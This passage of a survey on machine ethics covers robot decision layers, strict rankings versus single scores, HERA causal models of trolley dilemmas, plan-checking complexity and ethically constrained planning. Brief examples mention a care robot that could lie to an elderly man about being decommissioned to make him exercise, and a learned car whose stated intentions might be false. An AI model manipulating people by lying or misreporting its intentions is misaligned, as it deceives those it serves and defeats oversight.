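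The planner runs only when all of the controller's proposals fail, so the layer does not spend time planning unnecessary rescues. But if one proposal leaves the proxy just outside the threshold, the planner never looks for an option that would leave the proxy much safer.

The fourth module of the layer is a recorder. Winfield and Marina Jirotka had argued that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. Bremner and colleagues built one. On each cycle it logs the time, the positions of the robots, the tasks under consideration and their scores on each measure. It also logs the agent's beliefs, the rule the agent applied, the results of the comparisons and the task the agent chose.

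They consider records of sensor data and control signals insufficient, because a person also needs to follow how the robot got from the data to its decision. In the example above, the log would show that both blocking tasks kept the proxy far enough away and that the order then decided between them. An investigator who thought the robot should have blocked the path early could see at once that the 1.5-metre threshold was the reason it didn't. The single-score robot's log would show scores of 1.67 and 0.25 for two options, and the investigator would have to work back through the formula. With either log, someone would have to compare a forecast with what happened next to find out that it was wrong.

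Bremner and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to examine the records, despite companies' fears about liability. Some partly automated cars already have data recorders, but the researchers note that manufacturers have let only their own experts use the data.

### Demonstrations with the ranked concerns

The arena was the same size as before, but the robots were slower, at about 2 and 4 cm per second. Bremner and colleagues first repeated the four earlier tests with the tie-breaker switched off. The robot kept itself safe when nothing else was at stake, walked to the dangerous table when ordered to, and stopped the proxy whether or not it had an order. They report one trial of each test, which they describe as representative of several, and give no success rate.

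In the rescue without an order, three of the five tasks would have let the proxy come too close to danger. The robot chose the earlier of the two remaining interception points because that kept the robot farther from the table. Because of errors in the predicted walking times, it approached the proxy from the side instead of waiting on the proxy's path. The layer replanned about once a second, so the robot could correct its course and still stopped the proxy.

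A fifth demonstration switched on the tie-breaker and lowered both danger thresholds to one metre to suit the small arena. The robot chose the later point, where it would have longer to wait, and met the proxy directly on its path. This interception was cleaner but much closer to the danger. The robot could choose it only because both points were already "good enough" on the first concern. Whether this was a good trade depends on how often the robot misses an interception, and one trial is not enough to measure that.

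### Can one number express a strict ranking?

No single score can reproduce a strict ranking on a continuous scale, as Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) prove for robot motion planning in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*. A designer therefore cannot use such a score to combine the advantages of both methods.

The usual argument starts with two options that share a value of the top concern but differ on the lower one. Their scores must differ, so there is a gap between them on the number line. Every value of the top concern produces such a gap, and the gaps cannot overlap because the top concern always takes precedence. Each gap contains at least one fraction, but a continuous scale has more values than there are fractions, so the number line cannot hold a separate gap for every value.

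The proof doesn't apply to a robot that rounds its measurements. If the robot measures three concerns in whole centimetres from 0 to 300, it can multiply the first by 90,601 and the second by 301, then add both to the third. The total will always rank options by the first concern, then the second, then the third. The score can also include the thresholds, by counting every distance beyond 1.5 metres as 1.5 metres. A well-chosen score can therefore make a robot comparing five destinations behave as it would with a ranking, and the practical differences are in how people set, read and check the numbers.

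The proof is a bigger obstacle for systems that search for new actions. Bremner and colleagues suggest replacing their hand-written planner with a machine-learning method that searches many possible plans for good ones, but acknowledge that it would need a single score reflecting how the decision module reasons. The huge weights above would guide this search poorly, because nearly every change in the score would come from the top concern. Razzaq and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping several promising partial routes during the search instead of only the one with the best total.

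An agent can rank concerns strictly without being irrational. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility. One axiom, continuity, requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Someone who thinks no chance of a fatal accident is worth a faster delivery rejects this axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result by the mathematician Melvin Hausner, who showed that an agent who keeps the other three axioms can still compare gambles consistently, using a ranked list of utilities.

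Under a strict ranking, even the smallest gain on the top concern outweighs any loss on lower ones. A household robot that followed such a ranking literally might never fetch a cup of tea, because every trip across the room slightly raises the chance of bumping into someone. Strict rankings therefore need a way to ignore small differences.

### Thresholds and tolerances

Razzaq and colleagues treat two options as equal on a concern if they differ by less than a tolerance the user sets. This is more natural than a fixed threshold, but comparing options in pairs this way can produce a cycle. Suppose the tolerance is 10 cm and three tasks leave a person 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16 metres from danger, while the robot itself is safest in the first and least safe in the third. The first beats the second because they tie on the person's safety and the robot is safer, and the second beats the third for the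 same reason. But the third beats the first because the person is 16 cm farther from danger. None of the three is best, so a decision module like that of Bremner and colleagues would choose nothing.

Their fixed thresholds rule out such circles, as the supplement to their paper argues informally, assuming that no two tasks ever receive exactly the same value on a measure. But the thresholds absorb noise only among options that are already good enough. Among options that fall short, if one task leaves the proxy 1.40 metres from danger and another 1.41, the robot chooses the second, regardless of its orders or the danger to itself. The tracking system's error could easily be larger than that one-centimetre difference. The margin in the single-score design applies over the whole range, which is an advantage in a robot with imperfect sensors.

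Thresholds also matter morally. If Bremner and colleagues' danger threshold had been 2 metres instead of 1.5, the robot in the worked example would have blocked the path early, with or without an order. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* calls a threshold for what counts as fulfilling a duty an "ethical hyper-parameter", a setting that designers choose in advance and that affects the machine's moral behaviour.

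In the 2016 version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield discuss a robot, proposed by Michael and Susan Anderson, that reminds a patient to take medicine. The robot accepts a refusal if both the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are below a threshold. Raising the threshold gives more weight to the patient's freedom to refuse and less to their health. Whoever sets it therefore decides how far the robot may press an unwilling patient.

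The ranking is also a moral choice. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), which lets the order of priorities vary with the situation, acknowledges that such orders often rest on experts' subjective judgement and have significant ethical implications.

### Which method is better?

Bremner and colleagues credit the single score with being efficient and easy to tune. The efficiency hardly matters at this scale. Ranking 30 options by comparing every pair takes 435 comparisons, which a computer can do far faster than it can simulate 30 possible futures. Both ethical layers ran about once a second, and the later one was limited by how many requests the NAO robot's own controller could handle.

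Tuning is a more serious advantage, because it lets a score express a compromise. Most people would accept a trivial increase in risk to carry out an urgent order, and a designer can allow this by adjusting a weight. A ranking can allow it only above the threshold, where it ignores differences in risk, and below the threshold it rules out any such trade. But a formula that permits the trades its designer wants may also permit others nobody intended, as with the robot that obeys an order while the proxy stops 20 cm from danger. Simple weighted sums also exclude some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights.

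The ranking is easier to read and check than weights. When the decision module compares two tasks on one concern, there are only three possible results: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. A model checker can go through every combination, which is how Bremner and colleagues later proved that their decision module follows the laws. Mistakes are also easier to spot in a ranking, because a reader can see that human safety comes before obedience but needs some arithmetic to discover that a weight of 0.75 partly reverses that order.

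A strict ranking seems the better choice for a robot with a few concerns that people already agree how to rank. The case for it is weaker when concerns have to be traded against each other, such as a patient's comfort against her independence, because the first concern would take priority every time it fell even slightly below its threshold.

### Two people in danger

Neither method determines whom to save when two people are in equal danger. Asimov's laws rank human safety above obedience but do not rank one person above another, and Bremner and colleagues list this among the known objections to the laws.

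In the 2016 version of Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments, two proxies for humans walked to different dangerous tables, and the score for human safety was the sum of the two proxies' safety values. The robot went to save the slower proxy. Vanderelst and Winfield had not expected this and thought it could be regarded as unethical, since it would be more reasonable to stop the proxy closest to danger first and then try to reach the other. But the robot's ethical layer evaluated one destination at a time, so it never evaluated doing one rescue after the other. In ten more trials with the two speeds set equal, small random differences in speed determined which proxy the robot tried to save.

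They concluded that such designs need formal verification. Verification could have exposed the behaviour before the experiment, but someone would still have had to decide what the robot should do instead.

A strict ranking does not avoid that decision either, because the designer has to combine two people's safety into one measure for the top concern. One seemingly fair measure is the safety of whoever is worse off. If the robot can save only one of them, every option leaves somebody at the dangerous table, so all the options tie on human safety. The robot would then choose based on its orders and its own protection, and might save nobody.

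Adding up the harms avoids that result but rules out some compromises. Suppose the robot can spare the first person completely and leave the second with a harm of 10, do the reverse, or leave both with a harm of 6. The third option never has the lowest weighted sum, whatever weights the designer gives the two people. With equal weights of 1, the totals are 10, 10 and 12. With unequal weights, leaving the harm of 10 with the person with the lower weight always gives a lower total than the third option. Some people would still choose the third option because they think two moderate injuries are better than one grave one. A designer who agrees could make each additional unit of harm to the same person count for more than the last, but would have to decide how much more.

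## Judging actions with causal models

The robots described so far judged an action by where it would leave people, so they would give the same verdict on two actions with the same outcome, even if one achieved it by hurting somebody. To tell such actions apart, a robot needs a description of what causes what. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library that reasons from such a description instead of a physical simulation. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", takes a logical model of a situation and an ethical principle, and works out which actions the principle permits.

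### What a HERA model contains

Apart from the numbers, everything in a HERA model is a statement that is either true or false. The model has six parts:

- actions, exactly one of which is true in each option
- background facts, such as that it is daytime
- consequences
- mechanisms, one for each consequence, which determine whether it is true given the other statements
- utilities for actions and consequences, and for a consequence not happening
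- intentions, which list what the agent is trying to bring about with each action

The background facts come from a later version of HERA that Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues embedded in an agent called JUNO (*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*). Their example of a mechanism, "people can see := day ∨ lights on", means that people can see if it is daytime or the lights are on.

Mechanisms must not form a loop, so the program can calculate every consequence in order. It starts with those that depend only on the action and the background facts, then calculates those that depend on the first set, and so on. This calculation does the same job as the simulator in the Bristol robots, but it is much simpler because the basic model contains no distances, speeds or probabilities. If the designer has written that pulling a lever diverts a trolley, then in the model pulling the lever always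 diverts it.

### The but-for test

HERA determines whether an action caused a consequence by calculating what would have happened without the action. Action *a* caused consequence *c* if both are true and *c* becomes false when the program sets *a* to false and recalculates. HERA applies the same test to pairs of consequences to detect when one was a means to the other.

In HERA, doing nothing has its own action variable, which designers leave out of every mechanism. Forcing that variable to be false therefore affects no other variable, so doing nothing never counts as a cause. Through this modelling convention, HERA distinguishes causing harm from failing to prevent it, a distinction the simulation-based robots did not make.

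### One dilemma under three principles

A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would send it onto a side track where it would kill one. Lindner and colleagues model the case with two mechanisms:

- one dies := pull
- five die := not pull

The utility is −1 if the one person dies and +1 if that person survives. For the five people, it is −5 if they die and +5 if they survive. The bystander who pulls the lever intends the five to survive.

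Under utilitarianism, an action is permissible if no alternative has higher total utility. Pulling the lever scores −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4, so only pulling is permissible.

The do-no-harm principle permits an action if it causes no bad consequence. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, write this as a condition on an action *a* and every consequence *c*: Bad(*c*) → ¬Causes(*a*, *c*). In the trolley problem, the principle forbids pulling the lever because the one person would otherwise have lived. It permits doing nothing because the five deaths count as something the bystander let happen.

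The principle of double effect has five conditions:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences that the action causes have a total utility above zero.

Pulling the lever meets all five conditions. It meets the fourth because the five people would be safe even if the person on the side track survived.

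Now suppose there is no lever, and the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Only one mechanism changes in substance, from "five die := not pull" to "five die := not one dies". The totals are still 4 and −4. But the five would die if the man did not, so his death is a means to saving them and the push fails the fourth condition.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Do no harm | Double effect |
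|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Push the man | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do nothing | Forbidden | Permitted | Not applicable |

Utilitarian verdicts depend only on the utilities, so they are the same for the lever and the push. The do-no-harm verdicts are also the same, because the action causes the death in both cases. Double effect separates the cases because its verdicts also depend on whether the death causes the rescue.

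Lindner and colleagues entered the "not applicable" themselves. Taken literally, their conditions would forbid doing nothing, because an agent that causes nothing cannot meet the third or fifth condition. A robot on the footbridge would then have no permissible action, so a designer has to make an exception for inaction.

### Where the but-for test misleads

A boat example from Lindner and colleagues shows a weakness in the but-for test. An overloaded boat with four people in it is about to sink, and the crew can save three by throwing the heaviest overboard. He would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing him out is not a but-for cause of his death. Double effect therefore permits it, and so would the do-no-harm principle, although most people would say the crew killed him. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but do not use them here.

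The verdict also depends on how finely the designer divides up events. In the footbridge case, the man's body on the track stops the trolley, and his death itself isn't needed. If a designer gave "on the track" and "dead" separate variables, and only the first stopped the trolley, his death would become a side effect. Double effect would then permit the push, unless the designer had marked pushing as bad in itself. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Lindner and Möllney make a related point about the rule that an action must not be bad in itself. The rule permits pulling the lever in their model, but would forbid it if the modeller thought that pulling the lever and killing the person were the same act. They conclude that a verdict depends on the model of the situation as well as on the principle.

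### Judging whole plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and judging each step separately can give the wrong answer. A utilitarian check of single steps would forbid a step that temporarily makes things worse, even if the best final result depended on it. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore judge the plan as a whole. In their models, actions can change facts, and outside events, such as a trolley moving forward, happen at set times. The value of a state is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in it.

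A plan is permissible under utilitarianism if its final state is at least as good as every other state the agent could have reached. This standard is demanding because the comparison includes states in which the robot abandons its task. For example, a robot sent to make tea would violate the standard if it could have done something more valuable instead.

Under the do-no-harm principle, the checker reruns the plan for each bad fact in the final state, removing different combinations of actions. If the bad fact disappears in at least one rerun, the plan caused it and is forbidden. The checker has to try combinations because a harm can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a robot turns on two heaters, either of which would overheat a patient's room. Removing one action leaves the room too hot, so testing actions one at a time would identify neither as a cause. Removing both prevents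 the overheating, which shows that the plan caused it.

Only the final state counts, so a plan may injure someone as long as it heals the injury before the plan ends. Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers who object to this can add a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true from then on.

Doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm principle, so a robot that followed it could stand by while someone walked into a hole. Lindner and colleagues also formalise a stricter principle based on Asimov's first law. It forbids a plan if the final state contains any bad fact that some alternative plan would have avoided. This rules out standing by at the hole, but in both trolley cases it forbids every option, since each leaves a death that the other would have prevented. If a collision counted as bad, the principle would also forbid both options at the hole, because standing still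 would avoid the collision and intercepting the walker would prevent the fall. Winfield's robot avoided this problem because it compared how serious the two harms were.

For double effect, Lindner and colleagues treat the plan's goals as the agent's intentions. They also make the fifth condition much weaker by requiring only that the total utility of the whole final state be above zero. Suppose a lever would send a trolley away from one person and into five. The total is 1 − 5 = −4, so the plan fails. But if the model also includes ten people who are safe at home, each with a utility of 1, the total rises to 6 and the plan passes. The 2017 version does not have this flaw, because it counts only what the action caused.

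### How hard the checks are

Lindner and colleagues worked out how difficult it is, in the worst case, to check a finished plan.

| Principle | What the checker may have to search | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Each action in the plan, once | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm, double effect | Combinations of the plan's actions or their effects | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism, Asimov's first law | Everything that any other plan could achieve | PSPACE-complete |

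For a co-NP-complete problem, a violation is easy to confirm once the right combination of actions is found, but no known method always avoids an exponentially long search for it. A plan with 20 actions has about a million combinations. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder, and the ones here are as hard as planning itself. Utilitarianism needs only simple addition when a robot chooses between two actions, but it is among the hardest principles to check for plans, because the checker has to show that no alternative is better.

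These are worst cases. A household plan of five steps has only 32 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

### Double effect in other logics

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a richer logic that can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An automatic theorem prover checks the doctrine's conditions, which resemble HERA's except that the net benefit must exceed a threshold the designer sets. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would also require the agent to wish it did not have to act at all, but they left this condition out because it is hard to compute.

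Their program tests for means differently from HERA. It removes every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm, then checks whether the benefit still follows. If the man on the footbridge is removed, the trolley kills the people on the track, so he was a means. If the person on the side track is removed, the others are still saved, so that person was not a means. This avoids the problem of closeness because the test removes the whole person, not only his death.

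The test has a different weakness, as they acknowledge. It gives odd results when the harm and the benefit involve the same thing. A vaccination that leaves a patient with a sore arm would fail it. Without the patient there is no immunity, so the sore arm counts as a means to immunity.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the lever and footbridge cases with two people on the main track. The program approved pulling the lever and rejected the push, taking about four seconds for the two cases together. That is fast enough for giving advice or checking a plan beforehand, but too slow for a robot like Winfield's, which had half a second for each round of decisions.

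Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia use answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of statements that fit them. Lindner and colleagues report that the 2015 version of this work applied double effect to trolley cases, and that it identified causes from the form of the rules without testing what would otherwise have happened. The three later developed it into a modular framework for several principles. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, report that these include deontological, Kantian, consequentialist and utilitarian principles, along with double effect. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) also uses answer-set programming, to implement a definition of actual causation, meaning what in fact produced a result. A test of that kind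 could attribute the death in the boat to the crew, because its result need not depend on whether the man would have drowned anyway.

### Explaining a verdict

HERA reaches a verdict by evaluating a formula, so a program can identify which parts of the formula determined the verdict. Lindner and Möllney's program looks for two kinds of reason. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason is something without which the verdict would have been different. The clearest explanations cite a fact that is a necessary part of a sufficient reason. For example, in a trolley case with one person on each track, the program justifies doing nothing by saying that the bystander's inaction does not cause the death of the person in the trolley's path.

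Such a fact does not always exist. If pulling the lever would kill two people, either death alone is enough to forbid it, so neither is necessary. The program then has to give a longer answer, for instance that the action would be permissible only if both deaths were avoided.

Explanations can also take much longer to compute than verdicts. Lindner and Möllney's program explained do-no-harm verdicts very quickly but took several minutes on a desktop computer to explain double-effect verdicts, even in a case with only two actions. That is too slow for a conversation with a robot, though it would be acceptable in an accident investigation.

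People often want to know why a robot did one thing rather than another. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a care robot that wants an elderly man named Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned if he stays unhealthy. If someone asks about the alternative, the system makes a new plan that includes it, judges both plans and explains that they differ because lying is bad in itself and begging is not.

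*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) extends this system so that the user can also name a principle that the alternative must satisfy. If no plan satisfies it, the system plans without the principle and explains why the principle forbids the resulting plan. The paper uses a simpler test of causation, under which a plan causes a fact if the fact holds at the end and one of the plan's actions had it as an effect. Under this test, the crew would count as having killed the man thrown from the boat, but a robot would also count as causing damage that was already there.

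### Do the explanations help people?

Krarup and colleagues tested their explanations in an online study. They recruited 300 people and analysed responses from 245, after excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Each participant read the lever case and a robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with a reason based on one of three principles: utilitarianism, do no harm, or the rule that an action must not be bad in itself. Three of the six versions also gave the verdict on doing nothing. Participants then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgements about it, such as that pushing the man is ethical.

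Participants' predictions depended strongly on which principle they had read about. Those who read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man, and less likely to approve of doing nothing, than the other two groups did. These differences were somewhat larger when the explanation mentioned the alternative, but the gap between the two forms of explanation was not statistically significant.

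The study had no group that saw a verdict without a reason, so some of the effect could have come from the verdict alone. Krarup and colleagues have a good reply for two of the principles, which is that the group given the utilitarian explanation and the group given the one about actions that are bad in themselves both read that pulling the lever was permissible, but made different predictions about the push. This reply does not cover the do-no-harm group, who read that pulling the lever was forbidden.

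Participants read in one explanation that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, and they also had to assume that the robot would consider pushing a man inherently bad. That was a safe guess here, but the robot's verdict would depend on the number its designer had assigned to pushing. The study therefore supports the claim that people can pick up a simple principle from one example and apply it to a similar case. Krarup and colleagues say that more complicated principles, such as double effect, may need a fuller explanation.

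### Does it matter how a result comes about?

Pulling the lever and pushing the person have the same total utility, but many people think only pulling the lever is acceptable. If they are right, a robot that only adds up good and bad results ignores something morally relevant.

A defender of totals could add the missing consideration as a penalty, say −10 whenever the robot uses someone as a means. The push would then score −6, below the −4 for doing nothing. But with ten people on the track instead of five, pushing would score −1 and doing nothing −9, so the robot would push. The fourth condition of double effect forbids the push however many people it would save, whereas any fixed penalty can be outweighed if the number is large enough. Some people would see that as a point in favour of the penalty.

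Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which many participants made choices that fitted the doctrine of double effect, whatever their backgrounds or ethical views. These experiments are evidence about how people judge other people, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite work by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people judge such cases differently when the agent is a robot. It is therefore unclear whether the public would want robots to follow the same principle.

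Double effect can also forbid rescues that seem unobjectionable. In the hole example, the robot saves the walker by getting in her way, at the risk of a low-speed collision. If the collision is what stops her, a harm is the means to her safety and the rescue fails the fourth condition. The do-no-harm principle also forbids the rescue, because the robot causes the collision. Both verdicts seem wrong, since the robot bumps the same person it saves. The original HERA model cannot account for this because it does not record whom each consequence affects, a limitation that Lindner and colleagues acknowledge.

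The later version of HERA that Dennis and colleagues describe does record this. It includes a principle based on Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody may be used merely as a means. Under this principle, an action is permissible if everyone affected by the means also benefits from one of its goals. The walker case passes this test but the footbridge case does not, which matches most people's intuitions better than double effect does.

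These principles require someone to supply more information. Dennis and colleagues found that users had difficulty specifying the goals of each action, because this required them to understand the whole network of mechanisms. JUNO therefore requires only a list of goals for the system as a whole, and treats something as a goal of an action if it is on the list and the action causes it. This makes the designer's work easier, but it also makes part of double effect redundant. If the list contains only good things, the agent can never intend harm, so everything depends on the test for means.

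Intentions are harder still to obtain from a learned system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, one only to spare the person and the other because it has learned to like killing dogs. Only the first complies with double effect. The difference would matter later, when the second car met a dog on an otherwise empty road. A checker would need access to the system's intentions and prohibitions to detect this difference. With a black box, the checker could only ask the system, and the answer might be false.

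Lindner and colleagues have begun to let robots learn some of this information. In their example, a robot does not know whether baking a cake or killing three people is good or bad. It starts with four models, one for each combination, and gives each a probability of 25%. After observing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, it raises the probability of the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad to 64%. Its confidence that baking is permissible under utilitarianism rises from 50% to 80%. But the robot learns only the utilities. The designer still has to write the mechanisms and intentions by hand, and Lindner and colleagues leave learning these from observation or from conversations with people to future work.

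## Planning when outcomes are uncertain

In a basic HERA model, pulling the lever always diverts the trolley. A real robot's actions sometimes fail, and it needs to know what to do next when they do. Planners usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four main parts:

- states, the situations the robot can be in
- actions
- transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
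- rewards, R(s, a, s′), a number for how good or bad each such step is

The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state. A fixed plan is only a list of steps, but a policy also covers the states the robot hoped to avoid. The value of a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from following it, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. Under the best policy, the value of each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

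V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action could lead to.

### A small chance of grave harm

Averaging can make a grave risk look acceptable. Suppose a hospital robot can carry a sample to the laboratory through a busy corridor or by a longer, empty route. A fast delivery is worth 10 and a slow one 8. In the busy corridor there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the robot knocks down a patient and seriously injures them, which the designer values at −10,000. The expected utilities are:

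- busy corridor: 0.9999 × 10 + 0.0001 × (−10,000) = 8.999
- empty route: 8

The robot takes the busy corridor and, on average, injures one patient over 10,000 deliveries. It would take the empty route only if the designer had valued the injury at about −20,000 or worse, and designers have no agreed method for choosing between −10,000 and −20,000.

The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* traces the problem to expected utility's impersonal treatment of people. Under that theory, a large enough gain to one person can justify any harm to another, and exposing yourself to a danger counts the same as exposing someone else to it. Here the patient bears the risk and the laboratory gets the benefit. Some planners for self-driving cars try to correct this kind of mismatch by distributing risk among road users.

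The obvious alternatives also have problems. Forbidding every action with any chance of breaking a rule would be too restrictive, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed in work that Kolker, Dennis and colleagues draw on in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). A designer could instead forbid only risks above some limit, but would have to set the limit. If it rises with the benefits of the action, the robot is again weighing harms against gains.

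### Keeping the task and the ethics apart

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, leave the rewards to describe the task and put the ethics in a separate constraint. Their planner solves this problem:

maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

Here V^π is the value of policy π for the task, and ρ is a moral principle that classes each policy as moral or immoral. The robot therefore follows the moral policy that best achieves the task. They argue against simply adding moral penalties to the rewards because a small change to the rewards can change behaviour a great deal, and because a combined total trades ethics against the task at rates nobody chose deliberately. They also regard governors and consequence engines as short-sighted because those judge only the next move, whereas a constraint on policies covers everything the robot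 might go on to do.

Their first three principles are deliberate simplifications of well-known theories:

- Divine command theory: the designer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance at all of entering one.
- Prima facie duties: neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total penalty must not exceed a tolerance τ.
- Virtue ethics: in each state, the policy may choose only an action that a moral exemplar took in that state.

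The first principle is an absolute ban of the kind Hansson thought too restrictive. It worked in their driving tests because the car could control whether it entered the forbidden states, such as speeding. If they had forbidden collisions, and every drive carried some risk of one, the principle would have ruled out every policy that involved driving.

The second principle allows for risk but again averages over outcomes. If injuring a patient carried a penalty of 10,000, the busy corridor would add 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 to the expected total, and a tolerance of 3 would permit that route.

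A standard linear-programming solver can handle all three principles. The planner can describe a policy by the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The task value and the three constraints are linear in these numbers, so the solver can find the highest-value policy that satisfies the principle. If no policy does, the solver reports this, and the designers have to reconsider the task or the ethics.

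### What compliance cost a simulated car

Svegliato and colleagues tested the principles on a simulated car crossing a city of streets, county roads and highways. On each road the car observed light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy traffic with probability 0.2, then drove at the speed limit, 10 mph above it or 10 mph below it. The rewards were based on time. The "price of morality" is the task value the car loses by complying with the principles, given here as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

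| Principle and setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: speeding, or the normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplar: cautious speeds | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
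| Exemplar: cautious speeds, no highways or crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The cautious exemplar and the longer list of forbidden states reduce the vehicle's performance by the same amount. The exemplar drives at the normal speed in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic, which are also the fastest speeds the list permits. The designers gave the two moral theories the same content, so in this case that content affected performance more than the choice of theory did.

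Under the duties principle, the car used its tolerance as an allowance for violating its duties. With a tolerance of 9, it drove faster than its duties allowed on the first road, though in light traffic it did so only with some probability, and it drove properly after that. Few people would call this conscientious driving, but the principle permits it because it limits only the total violation over the whole trip.

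The team also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car to follow a set of rules. The car could speed in light traffic or drive at the normal speed in heavy traffic at most once in expectation, and could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert tried both changing the rewards and filling in the duties framework. With the framework, all seven produced the best compliant policy, taking 24 minutes on average. Changing the rewards took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies either broke the rules or made the car drive more slowly than necessary. The sample was small, and the task favoured the framework, whose tolerance expresses limits like "at most once in expectation". The result still supports the claim that rewards are an awkward way to state a rule.

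### Counting everyone affected

Utilitarianism did not fit this first version because it requires the planner to have information about who is affected and how. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) added that information. A moral community is the set of agents whose welfare counts in a decision. Simple duties define this community only implicitly. For example, a car's duty to stay in its lane protects other motorists but may not cover cyclists and road workers. Listing the community's members explicitly makes it harder to leave someone out.

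For each member of the community, the designer supplies the states that member can be in and how good each state is for them. Two further models connect the members to the robot. One gives the probability that a member is in a certain state, given the robot's own state. The other gives the probability that a change in the robot's state causes a particular change in the member's. With these, the planner can apply two new principles:

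- Act utilitarianism: the action must bring the community's total expected welfare within τ of the best achievable total.
- The Golden Rule: the action must not lower any member's expected welfare by more than τ.

A third principle, modelled on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, needs only the members' states and values. It compares the robot with others whose situations are the same apart from certain "veiled" facts, such as who has the right of way, and requires their prospects to differ by no more than τ.

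Nashed and colleagues tested the principles on cars merging from two lanes into one, where a car with the right of way could let another in or drive on. With no principle, it always drove on. Under act utilitarianism, it always gave way when τ was below 1.8, gave way in some situations when τ was between 1.8 and 3.8, and never gave way when τ was above 3.8. In a version where some states carried an extra risk of an accident, the Golden Rule permitted no policy when τ was below 0.5. At 0.5 and above, the car always drove on. The researchers consider it an advantage that a principle can rule out every policy, because this prompts engineers to ask whether the system should exist. But an engineer could instead raise τ from 0.49 to 0.50, and the car would then never give way.

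The extra models require much more computation. If the robot and each of four community members have 100 possible states, and the robot has two actions, then by the researchers' formulas checking two simple duties takes at most about 120,000 operations. Checking the Golden Rule takes at most about 2.4 billion, because the planner has to consider every combination of changes in the robot's state and each member's. In practice, most of those changes are impossible and the planner can skip them, so problems of about this size took less than a second. The largest case the researchers timed had 14 cars with more than 1,700 states each, which puts the upper limit in the hundreds of trillions of operations. Designers can reduce the work by using cruder models or a smaller community, but a smaller community leaves out people whose welfare should count.

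### Would the agent regret its choice?

Each of these planners follows one moral principle at a time. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) lets a planner use several moral theories at once, each with its own measure. The measure might be total welfare for a utilitarian theory, and only whether a theft occurred for a theory against stealing. The people responsible for the system can rank the theories or leave some tied.

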